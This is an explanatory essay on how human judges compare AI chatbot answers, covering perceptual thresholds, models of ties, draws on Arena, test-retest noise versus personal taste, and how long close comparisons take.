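Economists used to assume that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, would also be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people cannot perceive every difference in value. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, retells Luce's example. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will prefer the first to the last.

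Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. Each item x has a value u(x), and a person prefers x to y only when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where δ is a fixed threshold. Suzuki cites a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showing that, for a finite set of items, such values exist exactly when the preferences meet three conditions:

1. Nobody prefers an item to itself.
2. If someone prefers w to x and y to z, that person also prefers w to z or y to x.
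3. If someone prefers w to x and x to y, then any other item z is either worse than w or better than y in that person's eyes.

The last condition holds because w and y are more than two thresholds apart, so nothing can be within one threshold of both.

Luce described the threshold as a "non-statistical" analogue of the just-noticeable difference (JND). A drinker with semiorder preferences would give the same verdict on the same two cups every time, unlike Fechner's or Peirce's observers. The point about neighbours and ends does not depend on that simplification.

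### A chain of model versions

Suppose a company releases a series of chatbots, each a tenth of a JND better than the last. Each version wins 53% of comparisons with its predecessor. In a test with 100 comparisons, a version needs at least 61 wins to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level, and these versions will get that many only about 6% of the time. Nearly every release will therefore look no different from the one before. But the tenth release after the first is a full JND better than the first, so it wins 75% of comparisons between the two and almost always passes the same test.

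A chatbot could also get worse in steps this small, and a company that compared each version only with the one before it would probably not notice. The steps in Nie and colleagues' project were about this size. Keeping one old version in every round of testing is a simple precaution.

Comparing two neighbouring versions with a third can also show which of the two is better. If version 12 is noticeably better than version 1 but not noticeably better than version 2, then version 2 must be better than version 1, even though nobody can tell versions 1 and 2 apart directly.

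All of this assumes that the changes lie along one scale. If one release gives up some accuracy for warmth and the next does the reverse, the changes may cancel out. Comparing distant versions also doesn't show which release made the difference.

### A threshold with noise

Adding Thurstone's noisy impressions to Luce's threshold gives a model of ties. The judge forms an impression of each answer and declares a tie if the two differ by less than t in either direction. When the comparison noise is 1 and the quality gap is g, the probability of a tie is

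Φ(t − g) − Φ(−t − g)

The table uses t = 0.5.

| Quality gap | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% (either answer) | 38% | 31% (either answer) |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 1 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

A single tie is weak evidence that two answers are equal. Judges call a tie in 38% of comparisons between equal answers and name a winner in the other 62%. They still call a tie in 24% of comparisons at a gap of 1, where they would be right 84% of the time if they had to choose. A tie is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 1.

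Less noise can mean more ties. If t stays at 0.5 and the noise falls by half, as it might for answers that share much of their wording, ties between equal answers rise from 38% to 68%. Some ties therefore come from judges who see clearly that the answers are equally good.

Statisticians built similar models on the Bradley-Terry formula. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the two best-known versions, in which each item has a positive strength π, equal to e raised to the power of its Bradley-Terry score. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, item 1 beats item 2 with probability

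π₁ / (π₁ + κπ₂)

where κ is at least 1. Davidson's model of 1970 gives

π₁ / (π₁ + π₂ + ν√(π₁π₂))

where ν is at least 0. In both models, whatever probability remains after the two items' chances of winning is the chance of a tie. Setting κ to 1 or ν to 0 removes ties and leaves Bradley-Terry.

The Rao-Kupper model has a threshold like t. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that the judge declares a tie when the difference between the two scores is too small to distinguish. Davidson instead based his model on Luce's rule that the ratio of wins to losses should depend only on the two items' strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. If item 1 is three times as strong as item 2, it wins three times as often as it loses in Davidson's model, however many ties there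 are. In the Rao-Kupper model, with κ set to give 38% ties between equals, it wins 4.4 times as often as it loses, because ties replace a larger share of the mistaken verdicts than of the correct ones.

The models also give different tie rates for unequal pairs. If both give 38% ties between equally strong items, then when one item is nine times as strong as the other, Davidson's model gives 27% ties and Rao and Kupper's gives 15%.

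The choice of scoring method may matter little for the final ranking. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts make 45,900 comparisons of Chinese paintings, with ties allowed. Davidson's model and an Elo system scored the same painting higher in 98.5% of pairs. However, both methods were anchored to the same expert ratings of certain paintings, and the scores diverged substantially without them.

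A common shortcut is to count a tie as half a win for each side. In the table's example with a gap of 1, this gives the better answer 81% of the wins, which slightly understates the gap, since it would get 84% if judges had to choose. Dropping the ties gives it 91%, which overstates the gap considerably.

### Lines that differ by a pixel

*The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) studied declared ties in a task with a known right answer. In the experiment, 113 people compared pairs of lines on a screen. The longer line was always 240 pixels, the shorter one was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter, and people earned more for choosing the longer one. In half of the trials they had to choose a line. In the other half they could also say they were indifferent, and the computer then chose at random. Participants knew that one line was always longer, so they were never saying that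 the lines were equal when they said they were indifferent.

The threshold model fits the results well. The table's last column comes from setting t to match the rate of indifference at 1 pixel, then calculating the values for the other gaps from the trials in which people had to choose.

| Difference in pixels | Correct when people had to choose | Indifferent when allowed | Indifferent according to the model |
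|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 19% (fitted) |
| 4 | 66% | 18% | 17% |
| 7 | 74% | 15% | 15% |
| 11 | 85% | 11% | 11% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% | 4% |
| 30 | 99% | 2% | 2% |

The data also favour a threshold over Davidson's rule. For all twelve pairs of lines, the ratio of correct to incorrect choices was higher when people could declare indifference. At 7 pixels it rose from 2.9 to 3.6.

A fixed threshold without noise does much worse. It implies that a person who is indifferent between two lines once will be indifferent every time. Each person saw each pair five times with the option to choose indifference. In 518 cases, the person chose it at least once, but they chose it all five times in only 3 of those cases.

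People also differed in how readily they used the option. If everyone had the same threshold, about 40 of the 113 people would never have chosen it for the 1-pixel pair. In fact, 55 never did, and 21 never chose it for any pair. Duffy and Smith found that people who were more averse to risk, or who had a higher opinion of the computer's coin flip, tended to use it more. The width of the tie zone therefore depends partly on what people think of the option, not only on their eyesight.

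### Draws on Arena

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that two players are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this makes sense for chatbots in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They used about 160,000 public votes on text chatbots, search assistants and models that interpret images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each set were draws.

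Researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. Predictions improved when they left the ratings unchanged after draws, even though they still had to predict draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for the Elo rating system, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference.

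These gains are small. Elo's accuracy on the search votes, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. TrueSkill gained least, and it is the only one of the four systems with a draw threshold in its formula. This suggests that part of the problem is how the other systems handle draws, not that draws are uninformative. Tang and colleagues instead explain Elo's relatively large gain by the fact that it does not track how uncertain its ratings are.

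Across the 106,000 text votes, the difference between two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew. Draws were less likely only in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, by between 4% and 11%. This is hard to reconcile with the simple reading that a draw means two models are about equally good, because models with similar ratings should then draw more often than models with very different ratings.

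Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend more on the query than on whether the models are equally able. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity, from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no significant difference, although the most subjective queries were more likely to produce a winner.

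This is consistent with the threshold model, which concerns the gap between two particular answers, whereas a gap in ratings is an average over thousands of prompts. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, and the judge is right to call a tie. That tie gives almost no information about how the models differ. Matching answers like these should be most common on easy, objective queries.

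The model also predicts that ratings have only a weak effect on the share of draws over much of their range. With t = 0.5, a gap of 100 Elo points lowers it from 38% to 36%, and a gap of 200 points lowers it to 30%. Errors in the ratings would make even this effect harder to detect.

This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on gaps between answers that Tang and colleagues did not measure. One could test it by checking both replies to queries that have a single right answer. If the threshold model is correct, draws should concentrate where both replies are right or both are wrong, whatever the models' ratings. Many draws where only one reply is right would mean that visitors are missing differences that matter.

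### Preferences between identical samples

Food companies have studied the opposite mistake, in which people report a preference when there is no difference. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of samples meant to be identical. In their experiments with potato chips, only about 30% chose "no preference" when the form had one such option, and the rest reported preferring one chip to its duplicate. Moving the option to a different place on the form had no significant effect, but offering two or three versions of it raised the share of people who chose one to as much as 60%.

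False preferences were common in other studies too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that most people reported them for identical chips, orange juices and cookies. Asking people how much they liked each sample, instead of which they preferred, reduced the number only slightly. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, included identical pairs in a test of grapefruit juices. Americans chose "no preference" for 24% of the identical pairs and Japanese participants for 9%. Participants showed no clear tendency to prefer the first sample, so a bias towards one position does not explain the false preferences in that study.

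Noise alone would produce some of these preferences, since two bites of the same chip can make different impressions, but it cannot explain why the rate depends on the form. In the threshold model, 30% ties between identical samples imply a t of 0.39 times the comparison noise, and 60% imply 0.84. The extra options on the form probably changed how large a difference people thought worth reporting, and are unlikely to have changed how well they could taste. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) describes a general "preference bias", in which people lean towards stating a preference because the test asks for one.

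How often judges choose a tie is a poor measure of what differences they can perceive. If judges choose a tie 35% of the time on one website and 20% on another, the second may have more perceptive judges, more distinct answers, or a less prominent tie button.

Researchers in food testing deal with this by measuring a baseline. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (2014), Christensen, Ennis and colleagues discuss the "identicality norm", the share of people who state a preference between identical samples of a given product type. A company can then check whether its new recipe produces more preferences than the norm. Christensen and colleagues warn that an earlier test of this kind gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

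There appears to be no published norm of this kind for AI answers. Measuring one would be awkward because readers, unlike tasters, can see when two samples are identical. A workable substitute would be to compare two separate answers from the same model to each of many prompts. One answer may be better on any given prompt, but neither has an advantage on average. If such pairs produced 35% ties, while two rival models produced 10% ties and split the wins evenly, the rivals would be equal on average but not interchangeable.

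People can also notice a difference and still have no preference. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2018), 90 people tasted chips and fruit drinks, and some who could tell the samples apart still chose "no preference".

### Neither better, worse nor equal

The threshold model assumes that either one answer is better or the two are exactly equal, even when judges cannot tell which is the case. Some philosophers think there are other possibilities. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz considered someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career may seem better. If they were equally good, slightly higher pay for the lawyer would have to make the legal career better than the musical one. Many people would deny that it does.

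This is the small-improvement argument. Applied to the earlier pair of explanations of compound interest, the formula and the story, it runs as follows:

1. Neither the formula nor the story is better.
2. Adding a useful example to the formula makes it better than it was.
3. The improved formula is still not better than the story.
4. If the original formula and the story were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.

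So the formula and the story are not equally good either. Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable, with no fact about how their values compare. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they can be compared and are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thought it is vague which option is better.

If Raz or Chang is right, a reward model has a problem that more labels cannot solve. The model gives every answer a single number, so it has to rank the formula above, below or level with the story, and any improvement to the formula raises its score relative to the story's.

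A threshold can produce the same verdicts without any fourth relation. Suppose the formula has a value of 0, the story 0.6 and the improved formula 1.2, in a semiorder where a judge notices only differences greater than 1. The judge will find the improved formula better than the original, but will find neither formula better or worse than the story. Yet the story really is better than the original formula and worse than the improved one. Differences in comparison noise strengthen this reply, because the two formulas, like the two bicycles, can be compared with each other with less noise than either can be compared with the story, which is like the pony.

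Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every case. People know how coffee and tea taste to them, and may still deny both that one tastes better and that they taste equally good. The research on identical chips makes this less convincing, because people who confidently prefer one chip to its duplicate can evidently be wrong about their own tastes.

Repeated forced choices might settle the dispute, though verdicts of "neither" cannot. An experimenter could write a series of formulas, each noticeably better than the last, and have the same judge choose between each formula and the story many times. If there is one scale and the judge's perception is noisy, each improvement should make the judge choose the formula more often, even while the judge still says that neither is better. If the formula and the story are instead on a par, there would probably be a plateau, a range of improvements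 that the judge sees clearly but that don't change how often the judge chooses the formula. Pooling many judges' choices could hide such plateaus, because each judge's might begin and end at a different point.

The third condition for a semiorder provides another test. If three versions of the formula are each noticeably better than the one before, a judge with a fixed threshold cannot be indifferent between the story and all three. A judge who was indifferent in all three comparisons would therefore not be using a single fixed threshold for all pairs. This would not establish parity, because the threshold might be wider for dissimilar texts, so the forced choices would still be needed.

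More time and better information should also help distinguish a perceptual threshold from parity. Judges could reread both answers, see the differences highlighted, and hear an expert explain which claims are correct. If a perceptual threshold led them to say "neither", it should shrink under these conditions, and more of them should settle on a winner or on exact equality. If well-informed judges still reject "better", "worse" and "equal", and a small improvement to one answer still doesn't change their verdict, parity becomes more plausible.

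The experiment would need a control in which one option is certainly better. Duffy and Smith describe a study in which Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill asked people to bet on which of two rectangles was larger or to randomize between the bets. Most people randomized only when they thought both bets equally likely to win. The researchers argued that incomplete preferences best explained the exceptions, even though one rectangle was always larger. People can therefore behave as if two options cannot be ranked even when measuring them would settle the question. Pairs of answers that differ by one planted error could provide the control here, by showing how often judges say "neither" when one answer is better.

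## Whether disagreement is noise or a difference of taste

Pooling the verdicts of many judges hides who gave which one. If 55 of 100 judges choose answer A and 45 choose answer B, all of them might be unsure, each with a 55% chance of choosing A, or 55 might firmly prefer A and 45 firmly prefer B. If they are all unsure, the quality gap is about 0.19 JNDs, but two camps with opposite preferences don't share a scale on which to measure a gap. Thurstone's law covers both possibilities, since Case I describes one person's changing impressions and Case II adds differences between people.

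### Asking the same judge twice

If the chance of choosing A is p, two independent verdicts agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that both verdicts favour A, and the second is the chance that both favour B. For two wavering judges, p is 0.55 and the chance that they agree is 0.3025 + 0.2025, or 50.5%.

Two judges drawn at random from the divided group also agree 50.5% of the time, since the chance that both prefer A is 0.3025 and the chance that both prefer the other answer is 0.2025. Inter-judge agreement is therefore the same whether judges waver or have firm but opposing tastes, however many judges take part. Test-retest agreement differs, because a wavering judge who sees the pair again will repeat the first verdict only 50.5% of the time, while a judge with a firm taste will always repeat it.

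| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps | Two camps that waver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge's chance of choosing A | 55% | 100% for 55 judges, 0% for 45 | 80% for half, 30% for half |
| Inter-judge agreement | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Test-retest agreement | 50.5% | 100% | 63% |

The gap between how often judges agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other measures how much their preferences differ in a lasting way. If a judge picks the first of two answers with probability p, two of that judge's verdicts agree with probability 1 − 2p + 2p². Averaging this over judges gives a formula that contains the average of p². The formula for agreement between different judges is the same, except that it contains the square of the average p instead. Subtracting the second from the first leaves twice the variance of p across judges. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove an equivalent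 result for preference labels in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*

A third possible explanation is that judges think neither answer is better but the form forces them to choose. If these judges choose at random, up to 90% of the verdicts behind a 55–45 split could be hidden ties. Asking the same judge again would not separate hidden ties from wavering, because the judge could change answers in either case. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option would separate them, at least in their model, where a tie is a definite state of mind. But the experiments with identical potato chips suggest that a tie depends partly on the form.

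Psychophysicists have long measured noise in people's judgments by repeating trials. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, observers looked for a faint pattern hidden in random visual noise. In some blocks of 100 trials, the last 50 showed the same images as the first 50 in a new order. Since the images were identical, any change in an observer's answer had to come from the observer.

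### AI answers judged three days apart

One small test-retest study of preferences between AI answers appears in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026). Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, but only one drew on personal information about the user, such as preferences and recent events. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

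When people judged the same 75 comparisons a second time, they preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called that answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

Solving the agreement formula for p turns these rates into choice probabilities. If a is the test-retest agreement, the chance that a judge picks the answer he or she usually prefers is

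(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

This gives about 0.85 for the "much better" verdicts and 0.71 for the "slightly better" ones. Under Case V, these correspond to gaps of about 1.5 and 0.8 JNDs on each judge's own scale.

The standard errors of the two agreement rates are about 6 and 9 percentage points, even if we treat every comparison as independent, so the difference between the rates could be due to chance. The "slightly better" rate is also consistent with coin tossing. Participants could call a tie on the second occasion, which did not count as choosing the same side, so some of the 12 "much better" verdicts that failed to repeat may have been ties rather than reversals.

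Another problem is that the first verdict defined the strength of the preference, so, as with the Llama 2 ratings, first verdicts of "much better" were probably more reliable than the repeats. If 95% of those first verdicts matched the judge's usual preference, the repeats would need to match it only 77% of the time to produce the observed agreement.

The conversion also assumes that every pair in a group was equally hard. If some verdicts were certain and the rest were coin tosses, the average choice probabilities would be as low as 0.74 and 0.59. The average choice probability is also the highest accuracy any reward model could reach when predicting single verdicts. The researchers' own model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% test-retest rate. But a model can beat that rate, with a ceiling that could be as high as 85%, because it only has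 to predict one noisy verdict, whereas test-retest agreement compares two.

Even with these reservations, the study is evidence of noise within individual judges, since differences of taste between people can't explain why one person reverses their own choice. It doesn't show how much those differences add to disagreement between judges. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no rate of agreement between judges on the same pairs to compare with the test-retest rate. The researchers also selected pairs that differed substantially in content, and judges may be less consistent on pairs that differ less.

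### The case for taste

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of disagreement in two large sets of human judgments. In MultiPref, four judges compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five judges scored each answer separately, and the researchers treated the difference in scores as a preference. Judges favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where all the verdicts were ties or slight preferences.

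The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted what might have divided the judges. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
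| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer, the chatbot introduced itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a judge who expected one of them could prefer it every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes.

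This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from reading the answers, not from asking judges to repeat their verdicts. Judges may disagree about two answers of different lengths because they prefer different lengths or because they can't decide. It would help to know how often answers differ in length when judges agree. Noise surely contributes too, since judges who go back and forth between two answers disagree more often, according to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025).

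Strong verdicts in opposite directions look more like a difference of taste, but noise can produce them too. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, at least one judge called the first answer significantly better and at least one said the same of the second. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each judge says "significantly better" whenever their impressions of the two differ by more than one standard deviation of the comparison noise. Four judges would then give strong verdicts in both directions about 22% of the time.

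Some evidence suggests that people apply personal standards consistently. When Qiu and colleagues had people re-rate the similarity of the same two AI answers after a delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. Agreement between people on overall similarity was much weaker (0.373, where 1 is perfect). But one point is a wide margin on such a short scale, and judging similarity is different from choosing a favourite.

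Another way to test whether disagreement comes from taste is to specify the taste in advance and see how much disagreement remains. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), two of the researchers read profiles of imaginary students and judged which of two tutoring answers each student would prefer. They agreed on 69.6% of 204 comparisons. If they were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each picked the more likely answer about 81% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, although the two may also have read the profiles differently.

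### Verdicts with no settled preference behind them

Both accounts so far assume that judges have a preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated replies. Researchers call such replies non-attitudes, because people give them without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some judgments of AI answers are non-attitudes. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

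One analysis looked for inconsistency in two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. It counted a person's ratings of two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 (36%) were. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

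In 44 of the PRISM cases, someone had given inconsistent ratings to an identical answer to the same prompt. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion about the task and only one to a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

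These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They treated inconsistency about a greeting as a non-attitude because there was little to have an opinion about, and inconsistency about a controversial question as a constructed preference. The 44 cases also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

The results may not carry over to pairwise comparisons either. Someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 another may be unsure what a score for a greeting means. If that person compared two greetings instead, a change in how they used the scale would affect both and largely cancel out.

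More worryingly, raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms was related to how severely they rated harm. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link may be arithmetical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point difference. Still, developers cannot assume that inconsistent ratings average out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce better reward models.

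Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether judges know which answer they chose. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet.

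This casts doubt on the reasons that judges give, but it is weaker evidence about their preferences. The explanation page displayed only one answer, so judges could notice the swap only if they remembered which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. A judge could forget that and still choose the same answer when shown both. The pairs were probably also close, since participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Showing people the same pairs again would test whether they make the same choices.

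The idea of a non-attitude adds less to Thurstone's account when two answers are close, because a judge with no opinion and a judge who finds the answers exactly equal will both repeat a forced choice half the time. The difference between these judges matters more when one answer has a real advantage that careful judges can perceive, because better instructions or more time might then give the judge with no opinion a preference.

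### What more judges can fix

If the disagreement is noise, more judges will help. If each judge has a 55% chance of choosing A, the majority of a panel of 101 will choose A about 84% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Random errors also do limited damage to a reward model's ability to rank answers. When Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random 10% of training labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

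If the judges fall into two groups with stable preferences, a larger panel will choose A just as reliably, but 45% of people will still prefer B. Training a chatbot to write answers like A would then serve them worse, and the panel's consistent choice of A would hide this. It would be better to let users choose a style, or to have the chatbot ask what they want.

Current reward models are poor at showing when judges disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as decisively on pairs where judges disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual verdict.

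Mixed tastes can also produce a different ranking from a majority vote. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B. But A wins only 55% of its comparisons with B or C, while B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, or 72.5% on average. If every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry model will give B the highest score. That may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last, but the developer would not know that the ranking was a compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives examples in which populations with different average rewards produce identical preference data, so no training method could recover the average from anonymous labels alone.

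A reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer can at least help a developer notice that something is missing from the data, according to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to separate pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, and improved on standard reward models by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if each person judges a pair only once, the range could reflect either inconsistent judgments by the same person or lasting differences between people. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one acceptable answer and discard the others.

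### Measuring both at once

Researchers in aesthetics can separate noise from differences of taste by having people rate the same items twice. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then do it again a week later. Differences between items counted as shared taste if the judges agreed on them, and as private taste if they were particular to one judge but persisted a week later. Most of the remaining variation was error.

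Among women who rated the items by their own taste, private taste accounted for 46% of the variation in ratings of paintings and shared taste for 16%. For faces, the figures were 26% and 45%. Error accounted for about 23% for paintings and 18% for faces. Different women's ratings of paintings correlated at only about 0.2, but each woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average. Most of the women were fairly consistent, though their low agreement with each other could have been mistaken for carelessness.

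How much taste judges appear to share depends on which items the researchers choose. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that estimates of shared taste in faces depend considerably on how varied the faces are. If all the faces are about equally attractive by common standards, judges have little to agree about. The same should be true of AI answers. As models improve and the differences that everyone recognises get smaller, private taste and noise will account for more of the verdicts, even if the judges stay the same.

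An experiment on AI answers could have 60 judges compare the same 20 pairs twice, which would give 1,200 repeated verdicts. If these were independent, they would be enough to estimate test-retest agreement, the rate at which judges repeat their own verdicts, to within about 3 percentage points. Suppose judges contradicted their own earlier verdicts 20% of the time and disagreed with each other on the same pairs 49.5% of the time. The 29.5-point difference, about 60% of the disagreement between judges, would come from lasting differences between them.

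Some developers may already have part of the data needed to tell noise from differences of taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving judges some pairs twice to check whether they are committed to the work. That is reasonable for pairs with an obvious winner, but on close pairs it would penalise careful judges for ordinary noise. The repeated judgments would be more useful for estimating how much of the disagreement is noise.

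Memory is the main threat to this design, because a judge who recalls the first verdict and repeats it will seem to have a firm taste. Reversing the order of the answers and showing many other pairs between the two viewings should help. Researchers could also avoid exact repeats by testing one suspected taste across many prompts. For example, if someone chooses the shorter of two equally good answers in 18 of 20 different pairs, memory of an earlier verdict cannot explain the pattern. This method works only for tastes the researchers think to test.

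Lasting differences between judges may also come from the instructions. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one judge may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own verdicts every time, so their disagreement would look like taste in any test-retest study. A study could test for this by giving half the judges a vague instruction and half a precise one. If the precise wording makes judges agree more with each other without making each judge more consistent, some of the apparent taste was a difference in how they understood the question.

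## What a close comparison costs and what it tells

An experiment in which 60 judges compare 20 pairs twice requires paying for 2,400 judgments. The total time needed to rank two answers is the time per judgment multiplied by the number of judgments. Both increase as the answers get closer in quality, but the time per judgment soon stops rising, while the number of judgments needed grows without limit.

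### How long a judge takes to decide

Unlike Thurstone's law, the drift-diffusion model describes how a comparison unfolds over time. A judge gathers small pieces of evidence, some favouring one answer and some the other, and keeps a running total that starts at zero. The judge picks the better answer if the total first reaches a barrier at a, and the worse one if it first reaches a barrier at −a. The total drifts towards the better answer at an average rate m, which is larger when the quality gap is wider. Noise adds random variation to the total, with a variance of 1 per unit of time. A larger a represents a more cautious judge.

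The probability of picking the better answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−2am))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score difference of 2am. The mean decision time follows from it. The total gains m per unit of time, so when the judge decides, it averages m times the mean decision time. But at that moment it is either a or −a, so it also averages a(2p − 1), where p is the probability of a correct choice. Setting the two equal gives

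mean decision time = (a/m) tanh(am)

Here tanh(am) is close to am when am is small and levels off at 1 as am grows. As m approaches zero, the mean time approaches a². The table uses a = 1.

| Drift m | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 98% |

A judge comparing two equal answers still reaches a decision, because noise alone eventually carries the total to a barrier. Mean decision time therefore has a maximum, reached when the answers are equal, and close pairs come near it. With that maximum set to 1, the mean is 0.91 at a gap of one JND and about 0.98 at half a JND. Individual decision times vary far more than these means do, with a standard deviation of 0.82 for equal answers.

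Judges can become more accurate by raising their barriers, but they take longer to decide. With a drift of 0.5, doubling the barrier a raises accuracy from 73% to 88% and lengthens the average decision time from 0.92 to 3.05. Three quick judges who vote would be right 82% of the time and take 2.77 in total. One careful judge therefore seems slightly better, especially since three judges would each have to read the answers. However, the model assumes that the noise is independent from moment to moment. If a judge has misunderstood the question or is in a bad mood all morning, more thought won't cancel the error, but adding two judges might.

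### Reading time

Judges must also read the answers before deciding, and for long answers reading probably takes most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), judges took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked increased this to only 455 seconds. If deciding between equal answers takes 30 of the 419 seconds, deciding between a pair with a drift of 2 would take about 16 seconds less, a reduction of 4% in the total time.

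Comparing answers also takes more reading than scoring them one at a time, which reduces its advantage. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took about 10 seconds to rate an image caption and were not clearly faster at comparing captions, a task that requires roughly twice as much reading.

One way to save money is to collect more data from each reading. In the study of long answers, marking passages took 9% more time and produced 10.4 training pairs for each pair of answers. But most of those training pairs involve passages that an AI model had rewritten, so they don't help show which of the two original answers is better.

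### Whether close pairs take longer

The prediction holds up well in perception. *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* reports that people's subjective decision times were shortest for strong motion on a screen and longest for weak motion. This pattern was reliable in four of five people, and a drift-diffusion model fitted the decision times well.

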